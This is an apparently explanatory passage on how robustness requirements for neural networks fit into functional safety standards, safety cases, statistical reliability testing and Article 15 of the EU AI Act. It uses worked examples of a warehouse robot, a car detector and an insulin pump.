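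The boundary between Classes II and III seems unclear. By definition, the additional methods in Class II must reduce the risk enough. But the report places the car's network in Class II because methods are available. It works through only one property, how to specify the training data, and the methods it names are curating the data by hand and active learning, in which a program picks the most useful examples to label. It does not show that these would reduce the risk enough.

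The advice on testing is clearer about robustness, which it places after three checks on the data. Engineers should first check that their data cover every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis, then that they cover reasonable variations of each scenario, and then that there are enough varied examples. They then check whether the network's results stay stable when an input changes in expected ways. An annex links the effort to the risk. It suggests standard precautions against overfitting for less demanding applications, and calculating how far an input can change before the network's answer changes for the most demanding ones.

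### Changing surroundings and deliberate attacks

A network can become less safe after its release even if the network doesn't change. TR 5469 distinguishes two causes. In data drift, a familiar robustness problem, the inputs come to differ from the training data, for example because a technician fits a new type of sensor or winter changes the light. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes.

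In the report's example of concept drift, a machine runs faster than before, so the old safety distance is too short. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second, starts to brake half a second after detecting a person and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop. Its software triggers a stop when somebody is 2.5 metres away, which leaves half a metre to spare. The company then raises the speed to 3 metres per second, and the stopping distance grows to 3.75 metres. The robot now hits the person at about 2.2 metres per second, faster than it used to drive. The network still measures distances as accurately as before, so it would pass a robustness test.

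(The report's definition says that a change in the inputs accompanies concept drift, while its example describes inputs that stay the same. The example is closer to the usual meaning.)

To deal with drift, the report recommends monitoring a system in use and retraining it when necessary. Updating safety software has its own risks, so engineers should plan for updates from the earliest design stage.

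Its advice on adversarial inputs is more selective than a typical robustness benchmark. Before choosing a defence, engineers should work out how an attack would affect safety, who could carry it out and who would suffer. It may be appropriate to leave out protection if attackers could harm only themselves. A worker who puts a patterned sticker on his own vest to hide from the robot might be such a case, but putting it on a colleague's vest is not, even though a benchmark would score the two attacks identically.

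### Supervision and fallback

According to TR 5469, an architecture that can tolerate a failure without losing its safety properties is preferable to improving only the quality of the AI. A fallback is a planned response to trouble, such as stopping, slowing down or handing over to a person. The report describes three arrangements, which engineers can combine:

- A monitor watches the network's inputs, outputs or internal values. When it detects trouble, it switches to a simpler backup, which may just turn off the power.
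- A supervisor without AI keeps the network's decisions within safe limits, for instance by capping the robot's speed near people. Engineers call this a safety cage. If the limits are too tight, the robot in effect follows the supervisor all the time and the network adds nothing.
- Several networks vote. This helps only if they make different mistakes, so the report recommends different teams, training data and sensors.

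The monitor on a moving machine has to react while the machine can still reach a safe state. If a robot needs two metres to stop, a warning when it is one metre from somebody comes too late. Human supervisors can also make things worse. In the report's example, a self-driving car slows down because of black ice, and the driver takes over without understanding why it slowed.

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) applied a safety cage to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the charger may keep charging a full battery. The battery can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment or, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, in which heat sets off reactions that produce more heat. A monitor without AI checks the voltage and temperature, and can block the network's estimate before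 that happens.

This arrangement puts most of the safety requirements on a component simple enough to develop with established methods. But as Skoglund and colleagues point out, it frees the network of safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene in every kind of network failure. Otherwise some of the requirements stay with the network. In their design, the network still has to be robust to faults such as sensor readings that stick at a plausible value or are off by a constant amount, so they proposed testing it with deliberately corrupted sensor signals.

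Monitors for unfamiliar inputs can also miss disturbances. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on a network that helps control an electric motor. No method detected every type of disturbance. For several types that degraded the network's estimates, including added noise and a constant offset, none fully met the researchers' criteria. They recommend combining the monitors with simpler plausibility checks elsewhere in the system.

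### From a report to requirements

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but doesn't set requirements. According to BSI, a joint group of ISO/IEC's AI committee and the IEC's functional safety committee is preparing its successor, the TS 22440 series. The new documents are technical specifications, which can set requirements.

*Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body DIN's list of projects, gives the scope of Part 1. TR 5469 "describes" properties, risk factors, methods and processes, while Part 1 "provides requirements" on all of these and on terminology, techniques and architectures. Anyone who chose to follow Part 1 would have to meet those requirements. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI safeguards around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Engineers would use it together with a functional safety standard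 such as IEC 61508.

It is unclear from the scope whether Part 1 will set any limit for robustness. The examples of application in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* were a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so they may still change. Railway engineers are more cautious. The draft amendment in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) adds guidance on AI to the European standard for railway software but does not change its core technical requirements.

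### Road vehicles and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, covers malfunctions caused by hardware failures or design mistakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when every part works as designed, such as those behind the Tempe crash.

Scholz and colleagues explain the two main concepts in ISO 21448. A functional insufficiency is a limit in what a system can do or in what its designers specified. A triggering condition is a situation that exposes the limit. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on few images of people against the light may miss someone crossing in front of a low sun. A triggering condition resembles a perturbation, except that engineers choose it because it could lead to harm. ISO 21448 also directs engineers to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, which tests against a fixed list of perturbations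 cannot find.

Neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), although ISO 21448 has an annex that discusses machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, extends both to AI. It describes a set of safety-related properties, which include robustness and resilience. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what engineers should draw on when they derive safety requirements for an AI system under PAS 8800:

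- what the system has to do
- the safety requirements that the rest of the car passes down to it
- the definition of its possible inputs
- the safety-related properties
- safety analyses of the system
- insufficiencies that come to light in use

Robustness is thus one factor among several. Scholz and colleagues, citing PAS 8800, also define it differently from the general AI standards. Under this definition, a robust model maintains an "acceptable" level of performance despite variations that are reasonable to expect and do not change the meaning of the input. This replaces "any circumstances" with variations that a tester can list. It also excludes a detector that performs consistently but poorly in all weather.

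PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to the two older standards. It also sets no detailed requirements for products, because ISO considers the uses of AI too varied and the technology too changeable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division. PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component, but the paper argues that the older standards do not provide that step for self-driving cars that may ask the driver to take over. ISO has started work on a full international standard, and plans for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* to cover general requirements for any AI technology.

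### From one hazard to one number

The warehouse robot shows what the missing step involves. The hazard is a collision with a worker, and the company tolerates one in two million hours. At five encounters an hour, the chance that the robot fails to stop in a given encounter may be at most

(5 × 10⁻⁷) / 5 = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million

Nobody could show by testing on people that a camera network alone fails in at most one encounter in ten million. The company therefore adds a laser scanner, which works without AI and fails to stop the robot in at most one encounter in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the network can fail in up to one encounter in 1,000 and the system still meets the limit, because 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 is one in ten million.

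The engineers still have to say what counts as a failure of the network. The robot needs 2 metres to stop and brakes when the network reports a person at 2.5 metres. If the network reports 2.5 metres when the true distance is 1.9, the robot brakes too late. An overestimate of up to half a metre is safe, and an underestimate only makes the robot stop too early. The hazard record supplies the conditions, which here are dim light and dust on the lens. The requirement then reads:

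*In light between 50 and 1,000 lux, with dust on up to 5% of the lens, the network shall overestimate a person's distance by more than 0.5 metres in no more than one encounter in 1,000.*

This requirement limits how bad the result may be, rather than how much worse it may be than with a clean lens in a bright hall. Every number in it depends on decisions about the rest of the system. For example, a faster robot would need a smaller error limit or an earlier stop, and a better scanner would allow the network to fail more often.

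The weakest point is the assumption that the camera and the scanner fail independently. If one encounter in 10,000 takes place in a cloud of dust that blinds both, the robot will fail to stop at least that often, a thousand times more often than the company can tolerate. This would be true even if the network met its own requirement in the listed conditions.

Scholz and colleagues derived a real requirement in a similar way. Their network estimates the angle of a motor's rotor from electrical currents and voltages, so the motor needs no separate position sensor. They simulated errors in the angle and checked how far the motor's speed deviated, with a limit of 2% and a duration of 10 milliseconds. From the results, they chose a cautious tolerance of 3 degrees either way and required at least 95% of the estimates to stay within it under each listed disturbance. The network met this requirement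 for most disturbances, but a constant offset in its inputs could push it below 95%.

The derivation from speed to angle is careful, but the paper doesn't identify the hazard behind the 2% limit, such as a car that accelerates unexpectedly, and the 95% is an assumption. That makes it hard to judge whether the number is strict enough. The requirement allows one estimate in 20 to be wrong by any amount and doesn't specify whether wrong estimates may be consecutive, which matters because the 6,000-rpm test motor makes a full turn in 10 milliseconds.

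Some of the tests were also nearly impossible to fail. To simulate signal dropouts, the researchers altered only about 1% of the data, so the network would probably have scored above 95% even if it had got every altered case wrong. A requirement derived from the hazard would more likely have been based on how many dropouts made the motor misbehave.

### What each starting point misses

An engineer who starts from performance may treat errors as equal when their consequences differ, as the accuracy score did with missed pedestrians and false alarms. Skoglund and colleagues started from the hazard, so they concentrated on low readings of the battery's charge and avoided this problem. Starting from performance also leaves out the safety benefit of a laser scanner, because the scanner does not make the network any better at its task.

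Starting from harm has a different weakness, because the requirements cover only the hazards people have listed. If nobody at a carmaker thinks of people crossing away from a crosswalk, no requirement will cover them. A broad robustness test can reveal a weakness before anyone has worked out whom it might hurt. The functional safety standards also define harm as narrowly as TR 24028 does, so a robot's recording of workers' conversations doesn't count as a hazard. The standards don't require a machine to be useful either, so a robot that never leaves its charging station would meet them.

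Calculations based on harm can hide unequal risks as well. Suppose the robot's network makes a dangerous error in 0.05% of encounters in normal light and in 2% of encounters in dim light, and that only one encounter in a hundred happens in dim light. The average is about 0.07%, which is below the limit of one in 1,000, so the network passes if the company applies the limit to the average. But for someone who works the night shift in dim light, the chance that the robot fails to stop is 20 times what the company meant to tolerate. A test that compared normal and dim light would have shown the difference.

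Some companies cannot start from the harm a failure could cause. A supplier may sell the same distance-measuring network to makers of warehouse robots, hospital beds and lawnmowers without knowing how fast each machine moves or who will be near it. The supplier can only measure how the network performs in many conditions and publish the results. Each manufacturer must then work out which results matter for its own hazards, and the supplier may not have tested some of the conditions that manufacturer needs.

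## How does a robustness result support a safety argument?

A supplier can report that its network measures distances well in dim light, but the robot's manufacturer has to show what that means for the safety of people in a warehouse. Engineers often do this in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting. A safety case for a robot in a warehouse therefore doesn't cover the same robot in a hospital.

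### Claims, reasoning and evidence

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe in this warehouse". Nobody can test that directly, so engineers break it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a test report or a proof. At each step they have to explain why the narrower claims together are enough to support the broader one.

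The warehouse robot with a camera network and a laser scanner could have a safety case whose main claim is that the robot fails to stop for a person in at most one encounter in ten million.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The scanner fails in at most one encounter in 10,000 | Tests of the scanner |
| The network makes a dangerous error in at most one encounter in 1,000, in listed conditions | Robustness tests in dim light and dust |
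| The scanner and the network fail independently | Analysis of causes that could affect both |
| The listed conditions are the ones that occur | Measurements in the warehouse |

The robustness result supports only the second claim. Supporting the third still requires ruling out shared causes of failure, such as a cloud of dust that blinds both sensors. The limit of one in ten million comes from the hazard analysis.

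### From a system requirement to a robustness requirement

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives detailed steps for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. It has six stages, from defining the scope to putting the model into use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a network that triggers a car's emergency brake for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

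The method starts from safety requirements that other engineers have already derived for the whole system. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car is 50 metres from a crossing, and its detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing "in their correct position". "Correct position" has no defined meaning for a network that draws boxes around people in an image, so the engineers translate the requirement into a limit on the boxes, none of which may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

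They then refine this into performance requirements and robustness requirements. A performance requirement might be that the network must locate a feature to within five pixels, or identify anyone in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. A robustness requirement might be that it must perform as required throughout a defined range of lighting, or identify people whatever their pose. AMLAS always requires both kinds, and ties them to the outputs that matter for safety. For instance, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

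The lighting requirement, like the warehouse robot's, sets a minimum level of performance rather than a maximum drop. The numbers in the performance requirements are harder to defend, because a five-pixel error corresponds to five times as great a distance for a person 50 metres away as for one 10 metres away, and the guidance doesn't derive the 0.93 from a tolerable accident rate.

AMLAS includes a way to check whether performance requirements are strict enough. Before training a network, engineers can simulate a system that meets the requirements in a set of traffic situations. If the simulated detector misses seven people in a hundred and the car hits some of them, the requirement is too weak. The rest of the car may also compensate for some misses. For example, if the detector finds someone and then loses them for a few frames, the car's software can assume the person is still there.

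To verify the finished network, testers use data that the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues warn that some mathematically sound results are of little use for this. For example, a proof that the network's answer for one image stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how well the network will work in rain. They prefer tests whose results a safety engineer can relate to road conditions, such as how much blur from dirt on the lens the network can tolerate.

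The last stage covers the assumptions behind the tests. If engineers have verified a detector only for daylight, the car must measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, so an AMLAS case for the detector in Uber's car could have been flawless even though the car's design left emergency braking to the operator.

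Researchers have since adapted the method to other kinds of AI. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers driving models that combine vision, language and action.

### Breaking down "lack of robustness"

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* starts from a list of known weaknesses of AI and has engineers show that each one is absent or under control. AMLAS, by contrast, makes no assumptions about what is likely to go wrong with a particular kind of AI. The paper's case study is a driverless regional train that uses a neural network to mark which pixels of a camera image show the track. "Lack of robustness" is one item on the list, which is divided into three goals.

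| Goal | Requirement that someone can check |
| --- | --- |
| Robustness to deliberate attacks is not relevant here | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve a written argument |
| The detector is robust enough in the adverse conditions of its intended domain | Its score in each listed condition reaches the threshold for that condition |
| A search for unknown weaknesses has found none | Its score on the examples from that search reaches a threshold |

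For the second goal, the listed conditions are sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortions. The score measures overlap. It is the area that both the network and the correct labels mark as track, divided by the area that either marks. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 of them plus 100 others, the score is 900/1,100, or 82%. As in AMLAS, the requirement sets a minimum score rather than a maximum drop in score. The threshold for each condition should reflect how likely and serious that condition is, but the paper proposes no values.

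Real photographs of every condition are scarce, so the engineers alter ordinary ones. They must then also argue that the altered images resemble real fog or rain closely enough. The paper treats this as a separate concern and requires comparing the network's performance and internal activity on real and altered images.

The first goal is unusual because engineers reach it without testing the network. The paper gives two reasons for leaving out adversarial robustness. The project's risk analysis found a negligible chance that anyone would craft images to mislead the train, and academics doubt the benefit of testing and hardening models against such attacks. The first reason is plausible, since a saboteur has simpler ways to endanger a train, but it depends on what attackers can do and want, which may change. The second is weak because it rests on one reference from 2017, and doubts about a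 defence don't make an attack less dangerous.

Such an omission can still be legitimate if others can check the reasoning. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each "defeater", a doubt that could undermine a safety case. The record contains the reasons for raising or dismissing the doubt, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. For the train, it might list the assumption that outsiders cannot alter the camera images. Engineers would then know to reopen the question if someone later connects the cameras to a public network.

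The third goal's requirement covers the examples that the search finds but doesn't specify how hard a team must search, so a careless team could meet it more easily than a thorough one. More broadly, the paper acknowledges that dealing with every concern on the list does not provide an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

### How often each condition occurs

To get such an estimate, engineers need to know how often the system meets each condition as well as how it performs there. The first of these is its operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the two by multiplying and adding:

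overall failure probability = sum of (share of demands in a condition × failure probability in that condition)

A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as a person stepping into a car's path. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car encounters three conditions.

| Condition | Share of demands | Failures per demand | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear weather | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
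| Dusk | 8% | 0.0001 | 0.000008 |
| Fog | 2% | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.000117 |

The car fails about once in 8,500 demands. Fog is present in one demand in 50 but accounts for about 85% of the failures. Halving the failure rate in clear weather would reduce the overall rate by only 4%.

A fallback that recognises fog in 90% of the foggy cases and stops the car safely before it reaches anyone would cut the contribution from fog to 0.00001 and the total to 0.000027, or about one failure in 37,000 demands. The car would then fail less than a quarter as often, even though the detector is no more robust.

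The calculation assumes that stopping is safe. If stopping in fog led to a collision once in 200 times, as often as the car fails when it drives on, the fallback would not reduce the risk. The calculation also assumes that the fog the car overlooks is no worse than other fog. If the detector fails in 2% of those cases, the total is 0.000057, about twice the earlier figure.

Dong and colleagues apply the same sum on a much finer scale. They divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. In each cell they run a local robustness test, which estimates how often the network is wrong, and they weight the result by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. The test compares the network's answers with the correct ones, so a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture would not pass.

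The demonstration used points in a square, divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' error rates was 0.30%, but the average weighted by how often inputs fell in each cell was 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes in a region where inputs were common. A developer who ignored the weighting would have been too optimistic. The paper's upper limit for the weighted average, given with 97.5% confidence, is also 0.49%, which looks too low. It matches the paper's formula only if the numbers listed as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit should be about 0.9%.

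Camera images have far too many cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compress the images to a few numbers, estimate the profile from these and test only a sample of cells. In one experiment, a small wheeled robot had to recognise traffic signs. Training it to resist adversarial inputs made it more resistant to small changes but cut a standard detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that such a large loss can make a system less reliable overall.

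### How much testing a claim requires

The failure rates in the fog example were given, but in practice engineers have to estimate them. Suppose the safety case requires fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of completing *n* independent demands without a failure would be

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 30,000 demands this is just under 5%, so a run of 30,000 demands without a failure supports the claim with 95% confidence. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same figure. Reaching 99% confidence requires 46,000 demands without a failure. If the car fails once and the testers continue without changing it, they need about 47,000 demands in total for 95% confidence.

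A system that meets the limit can still fail this test. The car with the fallback fails only 0.27 times in 10,000 demands, well within the limit, but it has only a 44% chance of getting through 30,000 demands without a failure. A manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a system with a failure rate far below the limit.

The warehouse robot shows why engineers divide a claim into parts. At five encounters an hour, testing the whole robot to a failure rate of one in ten million encounters would take 30 million encounters, or almost 700 years of continuous operation. Testing the network to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 encounters, and testing the scanner to one in 10,000 would take 30,000. Together, these tests would take one robot about nine months. But the shorter testing time relies entirely on the assumption that the network and scanner fail independently, and 33,000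 encounters are far too few to test that assumption at the level required for the safety case.

"95% confidence" is also easy to misread. It means that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the claimed limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Ladkin describes it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, but that is a different statement, and that chance depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Suppose every system is either perfect or fails once in 10,000 demands. A system that passes then has a 69% chance of being perfect if one in ten systems is perfect, and a chance of over 99% if nine in ten are.

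In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how prior evidence affects the number of test miles a self-driving car needs. An often-cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues instead calculated how many miles would make it 95% probable that the car was as safe, using the most cautious assumptions that the prior evidence allows. They found that 69 million miles are enough if engineers are already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but that 476 million are needed if they are only 10% sure.

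In a safety case, robustness results can also combine with proofs about simple safety mechanisms to justify confidence before road testing begins, and so reduce the testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that fairly high prior confidence could bring the testing down to a feasible amount. The danger is that optimism can take the place of road testing. Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how confident people can be beforehand.

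### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 30,000 demands holds only if the tests match the operational profile and are independent, the model stays the same, and testers notice every failure. If testers miss half the failures, 30,000 demands with no recorded failure support a limit of only one failure in 5,000 demands.

If the profile is wrong, a car that fails too often can pass the test. Suppose a manufacturer tests the car without the fallback during a summer with no fog. The car's failure rate over a whole year is above the limit, but in clear weather and at dusk it has a 59% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure. With the right share of fog, its chance of passing would have been only 3%. Moving the car to a foggier region also makes the profile wrong. If fog accounts for 10% of demands instead of 2%, and clear weather for correspondingly fewer, the same car's overall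 failure rate more than quadruples, to 0.000516.

Training data often make this problem worse. Developers tend to balance their data so that the model learns every category, as Dong and colleagues note, and a balanced dataset is a poor guide to how often each category occurs. People may also overlook some important conditions. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

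Tests are not independent when one nearly repeats another. A carmaker might collect 30,000 video frames in which its detector finds the pedestrian, but if they come from 100 people crossing the road, they are closer to 100 tests than to 30,000. A hundred independent successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3%. Failures also tend to cluster in operation. Salako and Zhao explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that a system can enter a difficult situation and stay in it, or that a first failure can corrupt its internal state and make the next one more likely.

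Calculations show that assuming failures are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes far too optimistic. In some cases, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in clusters. A perfect record leaves open the possibility that the system has not yet entered a period of frequent failures.

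Keeping the model unchanged may be the hardest of these conditions to meet, because companies keep retraining. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, insist that a claim applies only to the version engineers tested, on the same hardware. After a change, testing has to start again unless someone can justify keeping the old results. Without that justification, a company that updates its cars every month would need 30,000 new demands every month.

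According to Zhao and colleagues, if a simple safety mechanism without AI provides most of the protection and stays the same, its test record may remain useful when the company retrains the network. But the new network may make different mistakes, and the mechanism may be worse at catching them. For networks that keep learning in use, the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires tests on both the earlier data and the new data, which would at least show whether a car that has learned to handle snow has become worse in rain.

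Recent work treats the safety case as something to update. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how companies run machine-learning systems, describes "continuous recertification", in which monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation when the model, the data or the operating conditions change. In the fog example, a car could count its foggy demands and alert the manufacturer when they passed 2%, but the alert would make the car safer only if someone then restricted where it drives. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes formally linking such operational evidence to engineers' confidence in each part of the case.

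### Objections to safety cases

Many critics worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to sell the product, and their task is to argue that it is safe. The published literature gives some grounds for this worry. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of literature for safety arguments presented together with doubts about them. The search often turned up partial safety cases that included no doubts, and it ended with six arguments from ten papers, some of them by the same researchers who ran the search.

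Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, accept that developers have blind spots about their own systems. They propose involving challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. In the fog example, a challenger might ask who measured the 2% and in which months. This should help, provided the challengers can see the raw data and the company cannot replace them with more agreeable ones.

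Any safety argument based on a list of conditions can fail because of a condition nobody thought to list. With the fallback, the car's total failure probability is 0.000027, which is 0.000073 below the limit of one in 10,000. If the detector always fails in some unlisted situation, such as a carnival parade, that situation can account for no more than about one demand in 13,700 before the car exceeds the limit. More thorough testing in fog, dusk and clear weather can't show that the situation is that rare.

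Tests on a random sample of real demands partly address this problem, because the sample can include a carnival even if no engineer thought of one. A situation that makes up one demand in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 30,000. The sample can still miss rarer situations, so a safety case also needs a plan for recognising unfamiliar inputs once the system is in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that many safety assumptions depend on the description of the system and its environment, and that engineers have to maintain the safety case throughout the system's life. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs can also fail, as the tests on the electric motor showed.

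Daniels and Tudor object to using such statistics for software at all, because software failures are systematic. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen almost four years of faultless operation before it failed on 29 February 2020. Their opponents, including Ladkin, reply that the randomness comes from the inputs, since nobody knows when a program will next receive one that makes it fail.

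That reply seems convincing for a pedestrian detector, which meets people in an unpredictable order. It does not work for the leap-year defect, because the date is not random and four years of operation did not include the relevant day. A safety case can use statistics for the first kind of failure, but for the second it needs other evidence, such as a code review or a test with the clock set forward.

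A long argument can also appear more certain than it is. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all necessary, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The robot's case has four supporting claims. If engineers are 95% sure of each, and their doubts are independent, they can be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

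Barrett and colleagues suggest that combining different lines of evidence for the same claim might ease this problem, but they leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms. They still think the exercise is worthwhile because it shows which doubts to resolve first. In the robot's case, raising confidence in the network from 95% to 99% would raise the total only from 81% to 85%. If engineers are only 60% sure that the camera and the scanner fail independently, the total is 51%, and investigating dust would be more useful than running another robustness test.

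## What does EU law require, and who decides how robust is enough?

The engineers who write a safety case choose a limit for each risk and defend it. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and will soon require some AI systems to be robust, but it does not set those limits. Most of the Act's technical duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

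A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking employees for promotion. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment. An example would be a neural network that calculates doses in an insulin pump.

### The text of Article 15

The first paragraph of Article 15, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. A pump that doses correctly when new but less accurately as its sensor ages could break this rule. The Act does not define robustness or say which level is appropriate. The second paragraph leaves measurement to future benchmarks and methods, which the Commission must encourage. The third requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in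 its instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the level of robustness they have tested.

Paragraph 4 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. With the pump, a patient might enter the same meal twice, or a phone app might send the time in the wrong time zone. Providers have to take organisational measures as well as technical ones, so a helpline for patients with a faulty sensor could count alongside better software.

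According to the same paragraph, providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". This departs from the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, which does not count a safe stop as robustness. Under the Act, a pump that receives impossible readings is more robust if it can stop calculating doses and switch to a slow background rate that a doctor set in advance.

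Recital 75 is part of the Act's preamble, which explains the articles but creates no duties of its own. The aim in its passage on robustness, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, is to prevent or minimise "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour", for instance by letting a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it detects anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries.

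The recital also says that failing to protect against such problems could affect people's safety or fundamental rights. TR 24028 treats proper operation as grounds for inferring safety, while the recital says only that poor robustness can lead to harm, which is much easier to defend. The recital also covers more than injury and damage, since promotion software can violate people's rights by making erroneous decisions about them.

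Paragraph 4 ends by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs. In an invented example, a police force uses software to flag false crime reports, and the software wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 genuine reports. Officers set the 50 aside without investigating, so the reports stay labelled "false" in the files and the next version of the software learns from them. A test against the files would count all 50 mistakes as correct answers, so the measured error rate would be zero when the real one is 5%.

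Paragraph 5 requires a system to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. It lists tampering with training data or ready-made components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidential information, and flaws in the model.

### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues compare these provisions with machine learning research. Researchers usually treat resistance to attacks as one kind of robustness, but the Act covers errors and faults under robustness in paragraph 4 and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. A false reading is therefore a robustness problem if sweat under the pump's sensor causes it and a cybersecurity problem if somebody sends it by radio, even though the network receives the same input and the patient gets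 the same wrong dose.

Whether a problem is labelled robustness or cybersecurity affects how a company can prove compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, refers to a shortcut for products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. If a system meets that law's cybersecurity requirements, it also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the company's declaration of conformity covers them. The shortcut doesn't cover robustness, so a company could rely on it for resistance to adversarial inputs but would still need separate evidence that the system works in bad light.

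Some cases fit neither paragraph well. An employee who fills his self-assessment with phrases that the promotion software scores highly is manipulating the software, but the company has authorised him to write the text, so he may not be an "unauthorised" third party. Paragraph 4 mentions interaction with people, but it concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a phrase chosen to raise a score is not clearly any of these.

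Nolte and colleagues also point to a tension between the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1 and "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Suppose a pump gives a dangerous dose once in a million doses, and a second sensor would halve that rate but double the pump's price. One dangerous dose in a million might already be appropriate, given the sensor's cost and the number of patients who could no longer afford the pump. But greater resilience is possible, so a strict reading of paragraph 4 would require the second sensor. Article 8 softens this by requiring providers to take account of a system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most pumps on the market had two sensors, a company would have trouble justifying a pump with only one.

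"Consistently" is ambiguous too. It could mean that performance must never fall below the level the provider declared, or that it must not fluctuate. A pump that became more accurate after an update would satisfy the first reading but arguably not the second. The first reading makes more sense for a law meant to protect people.

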